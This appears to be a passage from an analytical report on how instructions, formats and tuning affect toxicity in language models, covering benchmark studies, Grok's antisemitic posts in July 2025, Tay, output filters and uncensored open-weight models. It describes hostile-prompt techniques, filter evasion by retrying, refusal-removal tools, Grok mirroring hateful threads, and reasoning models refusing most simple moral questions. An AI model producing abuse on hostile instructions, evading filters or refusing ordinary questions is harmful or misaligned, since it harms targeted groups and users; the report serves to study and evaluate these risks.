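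The supervised model had lower scores than GPT-3 in all three conditions, but it may not have been more civil. Raters liked its completions least and thought they followed least well from the prompts, so Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many were very short or degenerate.

InstructGPT is better evidence about instruction tuning than about safety tuning. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user in InstructGPT's training data and did not train the model to refuse offensive requests. Later assistants were usually trained to refuse them, so they might not have followed the third instruction as readily.

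Telling InstructGPT to be respectful did not make it less biased by the paper's measure. The team used CrowS-Pairs, which pairs stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, and measured how undecided a model was between the two sentences in each pair, from 0 (certain) to 1 (no preference). InstructGPT scored 0.41 with no instruction, 0.24 when told to be respectful and 0.21 when told to be offensive. Both instructions made it more certain, but the score does not show which sentence it preferred.

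### Why following instructions works in both directions

A simple calculation shows why a better instruction-follower can be both more civil and more abusive. Let t be a model's average toxicity without an instruction, and f the share of cases in which it follows one. Suppose that following a polite instruction always gives a toxicity of 0 and following an offensive one always gives 1. Then the averages are

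with the polite instruction: (1 − f) · t

with the offensive instruction: (1 − f) · t + f

The difference between a model's toxicity rate when told to be toxic and its rate when told not to be is f, the share of instructions it follows. If two models both have a toxicity rate t of 0.25 without instructions, the rate for one that follows one instruction in ten ranges from 0.225 to 0.325, while the rate for one that follows eight in ten ranges from 0.05 to 0.85.

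The calculation also explains why InstructGPT's toxicity rose more than it fell. An average that starts at 0.234 has more room to rise than to fall. A polite instruction can lower the average by f · t, and an offensive one can raise it by f · (1 − t), so with t at 0.234 the rise should be 3.3 times the fall. InstructGPT's average rose by 0.166 with the offensive instruction and fell by 0.038 with the polite one, a ratio of 4.4. The calculation assumes that every score is 0 or 1, which is never true of real scores, so a close match would be a coincidence.

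Safety tuning is meant to teach a model to follow polite instructions and ignore hostile ones. A developer has to test both kinds to check whether it has worked.

### DecodingTrust

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested base and tuned OpenAI models on 1,200 non-toxic prompts and 1,200 especially likely to provoke abuse. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had either a neutral system prompt calling the model a helpful assistant or a hostile one encouraging abuse. The base model, GPT-3 Davinci, had no system prompt. Toxicity probability is again the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

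| Model and system prompt | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci, none | 31% | 100% | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5, neutral | 1.2% | 32% | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4, neutral | 0.3% | 31% | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5, hostile | 99% | 98% | 0.76 | 0.86 |
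| GPT-4, hostile | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.94 |

On non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability was 31% for Davinci and 0.3% for GPT-4 with a neutral system prompt, a gap of 30.7 percentage points. Changing GPT-4's instructions raised it from 0.3% to 100%, a gap more than three times as large. On toxic prompts both gaps were 69 points, but toxicity probability cannot go above 100%. Expected maximum toxicity was below its limit on these prompts, and by that measure the instructions made a bigger difference than the change of model on both sets of prompts.

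The 30.7-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because GPT-4 is a different and much larger model than Davinci, and OpenAI has not disclosed what it was trained on. GPT-3.5 is a closer match, since Wang and colleagues describe it as having the same number of parameters as GPT-3. Its gaps are almost the same, at 29.8 and 97.8 points, so size alone probably doesn't explain the result. But GPT-3.5 and Davinci may differ in more than their tuning.

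Davinci also had no system prompt, so the first gap comes from comparing different inputs as well as different models. The experiment has no result for Davinci with hostile instructions. GPT-3 became only slightly more toxic when Ouyang and colleagues told it to be offensive, which suggests that Davinci, given such instructions, might have been much less abusive than GPT-4, the tuned model.

The 99.7 points also cannot be attributed to the system prompt alone, because in the hostile condition Wang and colleagues repeated the encouragement in the user's message to make the models more likely to follow it. An operator controls the system prompt but not what users type, so this condition is closer to a hostile operator and a hostile user working together.

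Both gaps also look larger across 25 continuations than they would in a single reply. By the earlier formula, Davinci's 31% could mean that as few as 1.5% of its continuations were toxic. GPT-4's 100% is rounded, so it could mean that as few as about 19% were.

Finally, the researchers wrote the hostile instructions to be effective, so the 99.7 points are an estimate of how far someone could deliberately push GPT-4. Ordinary products with different system prompts would differ much less.

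### Which instructions and prompts work

Wang and colleagues also wrote 33 hostile system prompts and tried each on the toxic prompts, generating one continuation per toxic prompt. Some told the model directly to be abusive. Others gave it a role, disguised the abuse as a different task such as a word game, or asked for replies in the form of a computer program.

Direct instructions worked best on average. The three most effective prompts all explicitly asked for swearing, and the best of them combined that instruction with a role. Wang and colleagues suspect that long, elaborate set-ups were harder for the models to follow. GPT-4 was more toxic than GPT-3.5 on average, which they attribute to its following instructions more precisely, as in the calculation above.

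More toxic prompts sometimes produced less toxic replies. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write a new set of prompts with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.76 for the original toxic set. With the neutral system prompt, GPT-4's toxicity probability fell from 31% on the original set to 19% on the new one, and GPT-3.5's fell from 32% to 13%. Davinci's stayed at 100%. The researchers think the tuned models refused the new prompts more often because the abuse in them was more obvious. Changing the prompts alone widened the gap between Davinci and GPT-4 from 69 to 81 percentage points.

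### Reasoning models

DecodingTrust tested models from March 2023. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used the same toxic prompts on newer open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It studied what happens when developers turn an instruction-tuned model into a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

Developers can train models to reason through supervised tuning on written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning that rewards good solutions to problems, or distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a stronger reasoning model. Kini and colleagues tested all three kinds under neutral system prompts, prompts that forbade toxic content and hostile prompts. They wrote several versions of each prompt, so one odd phrase is less likely to have decided the result. The table gives average toxicity on a scale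 from 0 to 100.

| Models | Neutral | Toxicity forbidden | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 17.72 | 13.46 | 34.20 |
| Supervised reasoning training | 41.93 | 40.89 | 49.19 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.37 | 20.89 | 44.94 |
| Distillation | 20.28 | 13.77 | 45.14 |

The models with supervised reasoning training were more than twice as toxic as the instruction-tuned ones under neutral prompts, and about three times as toxic when the system prompt forbade toxicity. Reinforcement learning seems to have increased toxicity less, and distillation hardly at all except under hostile prompts.

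But the first row averages five instruction-tuned models, and each of the other rows includes counterparts of only some of them. The next table uses the paper's individual results to compare each group with its own counterparts.

| Reasoning training | Neutral | Toxicity forbidden | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 3 models | 24.0 → 41.9 | 18.7 → 40.9 | 47.5 → 49.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, 3 models | 9.7 → 31.4 | 6.8 → 20.9 | 22.7 → 44.9 |
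| Distillation, 4 models | 20.0 → 20.3 | 15.6 → 13.8 | 37.7 → 45.1 |

When each model is compared with its matched counterpart, toxicity under neutral prompts is about 18 points higher after supervised training and 22 points higher after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning no longer looks milder. Under hostile prompts, the supervised models were less than two points worse than their counterparts. A researcher who tested only with hostile prompts would have concluded that supervised reasoning training barely affected toxicity.

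The ranking of the 7-billion-parameter pair even reversed between neutral and hostile prompts. Under neutral prompts, the reasoning model scored 41.2 and its counterpart, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 32.6. Under hostile prompts, the reasoning model scored 47.2 and Qwen scored 57.4.

The supervised reasoning models seem to have become worse at following the system prompt. Their average varied by only 8 points across the three conditions, compared with 29 points for their counterparts. InstructGPT's tuning had the opposite effect, making it respond more strongly to instructions. The supervised reasoning models also refused 83% of simple questions about right and wrong, while the instruction-tuned models refused almost none. They may have had trouble following instructions in general, in which case their toxicity scores are weak evidence of whether they had become hostile.

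Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed civil even when prompted to be hostile. It scored 8.1 under both neutral and hostile prompts, and 6.3 when the prompt forbade toxicity. Its distilled counterpart scored 19.7 under neutral prompts and 50.1 under hostile ones. Hostile instructions therefore don't always override safety tuning, but a change to a model that looks modest under neutral prompts can remove much of its resistance to hostile ones.

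Kini and colleagues attribute the reinforcement-learning result to the method itself, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on code became as toxic as one trained on mathematics. However, these two models and a distilled model of the same size scored within 0.6 points of one another in every condition. This suggests that all three came from a common model that was already more toxic than the Qwen assistant used as the baseline. In that case, reinforcement learning changed the two models' toxicity very little, and the only remaining evidence against it comes from two versions of Qwen3-4B.

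The paper also measures how far each 1.5-billion-parameter model had moved from its counterpart, using KL divergence, which RLHF uses to limit a model's drift. For the supervised model, the divergence was 474 under both neutral and hostile prompts, although the difference in toxicity was 28 points under neutral prompts and 16 under hostile ones. KL divergence adds up over every token, so a long passage of reasoning can raise it without containing any abuse. A developer can use it to detect that a model has changed, but not to tell whether the model has become ruder.

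### Personas

A persona is a role that the system prompt gives a model, such as a chief executive or a cartoon character. Earlier work found that some personas made ChatGPT up to six times as toxic, but Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, found smaller effects with the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

The researchers tried several sets of five roles. They picked one set at random from a public collection and made another from the roles in that collection that had led to the most toxic replies. A third consisted of film and television characters known for foul language. They combined these sets with 10 randomly chosen requests and with 20 requests for a generic insult.

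| Role in the system prompt | Average toxicity, random requests | Average toxicity, requests for insults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.104 | 0.543 |
| Random roles | 0.068 | 0.387 |
| Roles with the most toxic replies | 0.192 | 0.503 |
| Foul-mouthed characters | 0.126 | 0.581 |

The user's request affected toxicity more than the role did. Without a role, switching from random requests to requests for insults raised toxicity by 0.44, while the largest increase from any set of roles was 0.09. The roles with the most toxic replies averaged 0.72 with their original requests but only 0.19 with random ones, so much of their apparent toxicity must have come from the original requests.

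Random roles made the insults milder, perhaps because a role such as a polite executive doesn't lend itself to insults. The foul-mouthed characters raised the insult score by only 0.04. That could easily be chance, because GPT-4 averaged 0.48 on the same requests without a role in another part of the study, 0.06 lower than in this table. With so few roles and requests, the study is better evidence that personas can have small effects than of the size of those effects.

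GPT-4 readily wrote generic insults but refused when Zhang and colleagues asked for an insult aimed at a group such as gay people. A hate-speech classifier would therefore flag much less in these replies than Perspective did.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the language of the requests. Perspective gave GPT-4's German insults an average score of 0.60 and its English ones 0.41, and the researchers advise users to be more careful in German. But when they had the German replies translated into English and the English ones paraphrased in the same way, the averages were 0.40 and 0.39. Either translation softened the German insults or Perspective gives German text higher scores than equivalent English text, so the original scores alone don't show that GPT-4 is ruder in German.

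Other settings had less effect. Insults of about 500 words averaged 0.38, compared with 0.48 when the researchers did not specify a length. Temperature had no clear effect on average toxicity, though high settings made very toxic replies somewhat more likely.

### Chat templates

The chat template is harder to test than the system prompt because it affects base and tuned models differently. A tuned model's later training uses its template throughout, and usually only the assistant's replies count towards the loss. The model may therefore have learned to be civil mainly in text that follows the assistant's marker. Without the template, a test sentence looks more like the web pages from the model's original training, and the model may continue it as it would a web page.

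Either choice of format can skew the results, which was already a problem in the comparison by Hawkins and colleagues. A fair comparison needs results from more than one format.

The OpenAI and Qwen experiments above do not isolate the effect of the template, because they changed instructions or roles within a format or compared different weights. One of Kini and colleagues' comparisons changed both the mode and the model. Under hostile prompts, Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched on had a toxicity of 69.6, compared with 20.3 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a separate model. Running Qwen3-4B with thinking switched off would show how much of that difference came from the mode.

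Zhang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the usual tests have models finish half a sentence, which people rarely ask a chatbot to do. When they scored GPT-4's replies to 52,002 varied instructions, the average toxicity was 0.027, and only 13 replies scored above 0.5. Several of those answered requests for insults or aggressive dialogue. Sentence-completion tests can still compare two models' tendencies, but their percentages are a poor guide to what users will see.

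### Base models as assistants

A researcher can give a base model an assistant's format without special markers. The researcher usually writes a few example requests with good answers, adds the new request, and stops where the next answer should begin. The model then continues the pattern.

Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred InstructGPT's reply to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. The examples nearly doubled the share of comparisons that GPT-3 won, from 15% to 29%, without any change to its weights. Part of the apparent benefit of tuning therefore came from plain GPT-3 not having been shown what to do. These ratings covered overall quality, so they don't show how much the format changed toxicity.

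Two experiments described earlier did measure toxicity in base models. A respectful prompt removed the extra toxicity of the larger Gopher models, and a similar instruction made the 4chan-trained OLMo-1B less toxic than the one trained on clean data. But GPT-3's toxicity score did not fall when Ouyang and colleagues told the model to be respectful, so base models evidently differ a lot in how they respond to such instructions.

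A prompt can also lead a base model to decline questions. For TruthfulQA, Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 six example questions with answers, either alone or after an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. With the examples alone, 3% of its answers were true but uninformative, a category that includes "I have no comment". With the instruction added, the figure was 20%, compared with 30% for InstructGPT, so GPT-3 was probably declining many questions.

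That was an explicit instruction to decline, so GPT-3's result does not show that base models refuse harmful requests on their own. Recent base models may be more likely than GPT-3 to refuse without being instructed to. If their training text includes the output of earlier chatbots, it probably includes refusals too, and an assistant's format could then make a refusal a likely continuation.

To test this, researchers could put harmful requests to a base model in a plain dialogue whose examples contain no refusals. Any refusals would then come from pretraining. Researchers would need to subtract the base model's refusal rate from the tuned model's and credit only the difference to safety tuning. A base model trained on text from before chatbots became common would make a useful control.

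### What a like-for-like test must hold fixed

Let Y(w, c) be the toxicity of weights w under conditions c, where the conditions include the system prompt, format and sampling settings. The effect of tuning under those conditions is

Y(tuned, c) − Y(base, c)

and the effect of changing the conditions from c to d for one model is

Y(w, d) − Y(w, c)

Comparing a base model under one set of conditions with a tuned model under another mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the conditions. DecodingTrust compares Davinci with GPT-4 in this way. If the effect of tuning depends on the conditions, as it did for InstructGPT, researchers have to report it separately for each set of conditions.

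The two models should share an origin, ideally as a base model and a version tuned from it with no other training in between. To isolate the effect of safety tuning, the researcher also needs a version with the same instruction tuning but without the safety examples, as in Bianchi and colleagues' experiments. To isolate the effect of forum training, the researcher should train one copy of a model on forum text and another on the same amount of civil text, then tune both the same way.

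Both models should receive the same test sentences as bare text and as a request in a plain-text dialogue. The tuned model should also receive them in its official template, since that is how people use it. In each format, the researcher can give no instruction, a request for civility or a hostile instruction, which makes 15 combinations of model, format and instruction. With 1,000 test sentences and 25 replies to each, the test needs 375,000 replies, far fewer than a full run of RealToxicityPrompts for one model.

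The test prompts should include both ordinary requests and toxic sentence openings, with separate results for each. Each instruction should preferably have several wordings. The hostile instructions should stay in the system prompt so that the user's message is the same in every condition.

Sampling settings, maximum length and the number of replies must also match. A base model given a dialogue often finishes the assistant's answer and then writes the user's next message. The researcher should cut the text at the end of the first answer, or the classifier may count insults in the invented user message as part of that answer. If models write out their reasoning, the researcher must decide whether to score the reasoning or only the final answer, and make the same choice for all of them.

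The same version of the same classifier should score all the replies, and the base model's figure should not be taken from an older paper. DecodingTrust reported a toxicity probability of 31% for Davinci on non-toxic prompts, while Gehman and colleagues had reported 50% for GPT-3 in 2020. The two studies used different samples of prompts, different continuation lengths and probably different versions of Perspective. The 19-point difference between their results is more than half the gap between Davinci and GPT-4.

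Refusals need a separate count, because a model that refuses half the requests and insults the user in a tenth of its other replies can get the same toxicity score as one that answers every request and insults the user in a twentieth of its replies. The number of test sentences also matters. If two models each produce toxic replies to about 3% of 1,000 sentences, with one reply per sentence, chance alone can create a difference of 1.5 percentage points between them. Using the same sentences for both models removes some of that noise and shows which sentences drew a toxic reply from only one model.

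## What have public deployments shown?

Public chatbots rarely allow a like-for-like test, because an operator may change the weights, the system prompt and the surrounding software within a few days. In July 2025, during a week of such changes, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic abuse and praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI blamed the instructions given to the model, not the model. Those instructions probably did trigger the worst posts, but xAI has not shown that the model played no part.

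### Grok's posts of July 2025

X users call up Grok by writing "@grok" in a post. Software gives the model its instructions and users' posts from the thread, then publishes the model's reply under Grok's account. If that reply is abusive, it can become part of the input for the model's next reply.

| Date (Pacific time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
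| 6 or 7 July | xAI adds lines about media bias and political incorrectness to its published system prompt |
| 7 July, about 11 pm | A software update brings back a set of retired instructions |
| 8 July, 3:13 pm | xAI switches off the bot's replies on X |
| 11 July, late evening | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation |

Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's published prompt now told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. In a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed the update made late on 7 July rather than these lines. The update had added "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that xAI had stopped using.

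Several of these eleven instructions were harmless, such as the one to reply in the language of the post. xAI said it had run experiments to find the ones responsible and had identified three. One was to be blunt and not "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was to write engaging replies like those of a human.

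According to xAI, the instruction about tone made Grok prioritize matching earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over refusing or answering responsibly. The effect could build up over several replies. Maginative (2025) describes an exchange in which a user asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot. Grok gave the name "Cindy Steinberg" and commented on the surname with "every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase. When users asked what that meant, Grok replied that people with such surnames kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. When asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", it named Hitler.

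Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1% of the bot's replies are abusive in civil threads and 50% in hostile ones. If one thread in ten is hostile, about 6% of all its replies are abusive. But a company that tested the bot only on civil threads would see a rate of 1% and might release it. xAI says it normally tests the bot with its system prompt and a range of X users' styles before making changes. Either xAI released this update without those tests, or the tests did not detect the problem.

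The update was live for 16 hours. xAI switched the bot off and announced the same day that it was deleting posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). xAI later removed the retired instructions, restructured the software and replayed the threads that had triggered the abuse to check that the bot no longer produced it. The company also promised more monitoring and published the bot's new system prompt.

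The new prompt still instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims backed by evidence, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. It also allowed the bot to ignore a user's demand for a one-sided answer to a political question. The change addressed one way people had manipulated the bot and suggests that xAI did not regard the line about political incorrectness as the cause of the behavior.

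### Was the cause independent of the language model?

xAI said that the root cause was independent of the underlying language model. This could mean that no change to the weights set off the posts, or that the weights did not contribute to them at all. There is reasonable evidence for the first claim and very little for the second.

The timing supports the first claim. The praise of Hitler appeared within a day of the update, and xAI reports that it could no longer reproduce the problem after deleting the retired instructions, and that none of its other services were affected. In the 9 July newsletter *No, Grok, No*, thezvi also noted that all reports of extreme behaviour concerned the public bot and not the private Grok tab. If the two used the same weights, the weights alone could not have produced the posts.

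But the retired instructions may not explain all of Grok's harmful replies that week. Before describing the praise of Hitler, thezvi describes replies in which Grok said that Jewish executives dominated the major film studios and discussed theories about why they promoted "cultural subversion". If any of these replies predate 11 pm on 7 July, the retired instructions can't have caused them. The published prompt or a change to the model might have.

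Outsiders also can't check xAI's account against its published records. xAI keeps a public collection of Grok's prompts on GitHub, but Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people was missing from the collection's history. That fits xAI's explanation that another piece of software added the line. It also means the public prompt didn't include all the instructions the model received, so anyone who tested Grok with it that week could have missed the problem.

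The second claim, that the weights made no difference, is much harder to believe. The lines that xAI blamed contained no request for hateful content. Instructions also affect a reply only through the weights, and models can respond very differently to the same hostile prompt, as the Llama and Qwen assistants did in the tests by Kini and colleagues.

thezvi was confident that a similar line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. This is a weaker objection than it looks, since thezvi was writing before xAI disclosed the retired instructions and was judging a line that seemed fairly innocuous. Telling a model to match the tone of a neo-Nazi's post is riskier than telling it to be politically incorrect. Still, nobody seems to have published a test of the full set of instructions on other companies' models.

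Musk contradicted the strong version of xAI's claim. On 12 July, according to Maginative, he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both excessive left-wing bias and "mechahitler", a name Grok had used for itself. He said he had spent hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He may have been talking about Grok's general political leanings rather than the posts of 8 July. Even so, he thought the training data limited what a prompt could do.

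### Rival explanations

One rival explanation is that xAI had recently changed the weights. Musk had announced an improvement on 4 July, and thezvi's newsletter quotes an observer who took his posts to mean that xAI was fine-tuning Grok. thezvi treated fine-tuning as the default explanation and suggested that emergent misalignment might have contributed. Grok 4 can't have been responsible, because xAI had not yet released it. xAI could have changed the older model without announcing it, but nobody outside the company has shown that it did.

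According to PC Gamer, Musk said on a livestream that Grok was "too eager to please and be manipulated", and later blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate it. Excessive compliance is compatible with xAI's account, since an instruction to match the thread does more damage in a model that follows instructions closely. However, Engadget reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references without being asked. Compliance with a user's request would not explain those replies, although earlier posts in the thread might. Screenshots are poor evidence of whether a user asked, because, as thezvi warns, messages to Grok could contain instructions hidden from readers.

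Beacken and Becker (2025), in *Chatbot Grok Doesn't Glitch—It Reflects X*, blame polluted training data and the platform's norms. Training data may well explain where the model learned its catchphrases and its ideas about Jewish surnames. But data learned months earlier can't by itself explain why the praise of Hitler began and ended within a day. Beacken and Becker say they don't need access to the training data to understand the failure, but they would need it, or at least the weights, to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the instructions.

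xAI could separate most of these explanations with the threads it has already replayed. It would run the weights from before 4 July and those from 8 July, each with and without the retired instructions, and score the replies from all four combinations.

- If both sets of weights produced the abuse only with the retired instructions, a recent model change would be unnecessary to explain it.
- If only the July weights produced it, and only with the instructions, the cause would be the combination.
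- If the July weights produced it without the instructions, xAI's explanation would be wrong.

Researchers could repeat the test with the old and new versions of the published prompt to see whether that change contributed. They could also remove the users' earlier posts from the input to see how much of the abuse came from the thread, then give the same inputs to other companies' models to find out how unusual Grok was.

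The bot's behavior before July may also be evidence. The instructions were retired ones, so xAI had presumably used them with an earlier version. If that version ran for months without praising Hitler, something else must have changed as well. xAI has not said when it used them.

### Other incidents involving Grok

Two earlier incidents also involved the system prompt. In one, in February 2025, users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could see the instruction because xAI let users view the prompt. Fortune quotes xAI's chief engineer as saying that the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out.

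*xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that in May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including a video of a cat drinking water. xAI said someone had modified the system prompt in violation of its policies, and afterwards began publishing the prompts on GitHub.

The harmful output in May and July differed in a way that fits the two explanations. An instruction to raise a topic should affect replies almost regardless of what users write, which is what happened in May. An instruction to match a thread's tone should do the most harm in hostile threads. In July, the harmful lines came from somewhere the published files did not cover, which shows the limits of publishing prompts.

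Text retrieved from the web brought back Grok's abusive output after xAI had removed the original instructions in July. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its answer. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports xAI's explanation and the change it made to the prompt.

In November 2025 Grok repeated a claim used by Holocaust deniers, writing in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus. The reply appeared under a post about a French neo-Nazi (The JC, 2025). When the Associated Press later asked about Auschwitz, Grok's answers appeared accurate, Newsday reported. The thread may have influenced the first reply, or xAI may have corrected the bot in the meantime. The first reply contained no abusive words, so a toxicity classifier might well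 have missed it.

Official action against Grok in 2026 has mostly concerned sexual images. Virginia and Oregon, for example, sued over them in November, and News' *Grok child sexual abuse scandal* (2026) reports that Virginia also criticised the system instructions as too permissive in its complaint. Other faults were unrelated to abuse. In August, a technical glitch made some replies nonsensical, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026).

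Notorious incidents are weak evidence of how often Grok is abusive. To measure this, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025 and scored Grok's replies with Detoxify, which flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%. Detoxify classed most of the flagged replies as obscene or mildly toxic, and none as a threat or an attack on someone's identity.

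The last result warrants caution because the period includes 8 July, when a reply recommended Hitler to deal with people who have Jewish surnames. That is an identity attack by any ordinary definition. The researchers took a smaller sample in July, xAI had deleted many of the worst posts, and Detoxify may have missed others. Migliarini and colleagues therefore call their figure a lower bound, and it is more useful as an estimate for ordinary days than for 8 July.

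The flagged replies also contain evidence about mirroring. Three people read all 366 and found that Grok was rarely abusive unless the user had given it a cue, typically by asking it to play a character or swearing at it. One user who used a racial slur while asking about boiling meat got a correct explanation of muscle proteins, full of swearing. Another insulting reply dates from March 2025, so Grok could be abusive months before the July update. That doesn't show it would have praised Hitler without the retired instructions, which may already have been in use in March.

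### An earlier case: Tay

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Users sent Tay racist and sexist messages, and it was soon posting such messages itself. Some users told it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a weakness in the bot.

Microsoft never published enough detail to show how much of Tay's abuse was learned from hateful users, although Tay is often cited as proof that chatbots become hateful this way. Some of the abuse was Tay repeating messages on command, which does not necessarily involve learning. With both Tay and Grok, strangers wrote part of the input and the bot's replies went straight to a public audience. Grok's model was far more capable, but nearly a decade after Tay it was vulnerable to much the same tactic, at least while its instructions told it to match the thread.

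GPT-4chan's bots were a different kind of failure because Kilcher had trained the model on abusive posts and expected it to write more of them.

### What filters catch and miss

xAI's first response on 8 July was to promise a check on replies before they appeared. An output filter of this kind withholds a draft reply if a classifier scores it above a threshold. An input filter, which checks the user's message instead, can stop an obvious request for abuse, but it can't foresee an insulting answer to "hi". An output filter sees the insult, but it may misjudge a short reply if it doesn't also read the thread.

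Let t be the share of a model's outputs that are toxic, c the share of those that an output filter catches, and b the share of harmless outputs that it blocks by mistake. Then

toxic outputs that get through = t · (1 − c)

harmless outputs blocked = (1 − t) · b

If 5% of outputs are toxic and the filter catches 90% of them, 0.5% of all outputs are toxic and get through (0.05 × 0.10). These numbers are illustrative. The table shows the results for 100,000 replies, assuming the same catch rate and that the filter also blocks 2% of harmless replies.

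| Toxic before filtering | Toxic replies blocked | Toxic replies shown | Harmless replies blocked | Harmless share of all blocked replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 500 | 1,900 | 30% |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 1,980 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 1,998 | 96% |

The rate in the last row is close to the one Migliarini and colleagues measured for Grok. For a model that civil, most of the replies blocked by a filter with these error rates would be harmless. The operator could raise the threshold to block fewer harmless replies, but more toxic ones would then get through. A filter with fixed settings is therefore more useful for a model that is often abusive, or when something has gone wrong.

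The catch rate is an average over all toxic replies, and some kinds are much easier to catch than others. A filter might stop nearly all slurs but let through "every damn time" after a Jewish surname. The classifiers that Hartvigsen and colleagues tested on abuse without swear words did little better than guessing until they were trained further. If a model's abuse is mostly coded, as it might be after training on /pol/, a filter built on such a classifier would catch far less than 90% of it.

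Users can also get past a filter by trying repeatedly. If each toxic draft has an independent 10% chance of passing the filter, a user who provokes seven of them has about a 52% chance of seeing at least one. A user who has found a wording that the filter misses can reuse it instead of relying on chance.

An operator can combine both kinds of filter. Suppose an input filter stops 80% of the messages that would have led to toxic replies, and the output filter catches 90% of toxic replies. If their errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.1% of outputs are toxic and get through. But if both filters miss the same coded language, the figure could be as high as 0.5%, as with the output filter alone. Two filters built on the same classifier or similar training data are likely to share many mistakes.

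### Hosted services and downloaded weights

xAI could repair Grok on X because it controlled everything except what users wrote. A company that hosts a model can change the instructions for every user at once, add a filter, read the logs or turn the service off. The same control let one faulty update affect every public reply for 16 hours.

Someone who downloads a model's weights controls how it is deployed. They can leave out the developer's system prompt and filters, and the model's output can go unmonitored. The developer can't withdraw or correct the copy later. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature, while the models' abilities are less than a year behind those of the leading closed models.

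Removing a model from a website has a limited effect once other people have copied it. 10a Labs found that uncensored models on Hugging Face had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, in formats that run on ordinary computers. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of them, Triangle104, disappeared from the site after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies of its models persist elsewhere, as happened with GPT-4chan.

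Whoever runs a hosted service decides whether to filter it, and some services offer uncensored models. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and offers it online. Venice.ai reports that the model refuses 2.2% of requests. Hobbyists then made 73 more repositories from the weights. 10a Labs also found 110 projects that connect uncensored models to the messaging service Telegram, where people can use them without downloading anything.

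An operator can also prompt a model for forum-style output without training it on a forum. 404 Media reported that Grok's website had exposed a prompt for a "crazy conspiracist" character who spent a lot of time on 4chan. The report doesn't show how closely the output resembled real 4chan posts.

### How many uncensored models are there?

Three recent counts put the number of uncensored models on Hugging Face in the thousands.

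| Source | Period or date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | To early 2025 | 11,598 | Models, by a broad definition |
| Sokhansanj | 2025 | 8,608 | Models profiled in the survey |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 | Original models, copies, merged models and datasets |

The counts use different definitions, so they can't show a trend. Only 28% of the repositories in the last row are original uncensored models. Most of the others are compressed copies, and the rest include 547 merged models and 178 datasets for removing safeguards. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort the repositories and did not check the results against human judgements.

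Production did speed up in the 10a Labs data. Until late 2025, removing refusals usually required some knowledge of how a model works internally. A tool called Heretic then made it possible with a single command. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after its release. An increase this large is unlikely to be a classification error, even if the totals are somewhat wrong. But it doesn't mean there were four times as many meaningfully different models, since people can run the tool on the same popular model repeatedly.

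*Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which comes to about 179 million in total. The tenth most downloaded model had 2.56 million, so the top ten together had at least 25.6 million, or 14% of the total. A typical uncensored model therefore probably had far fewer than the average.

The figure of 179 million downloads could also overstate or understate use. One person may download a model several times, automated tests may fetch it every time they run, and some people never use the model they download. But a single download can supply a service with thousands of users, and Hugging Face's counter misses copies shared through other sites.

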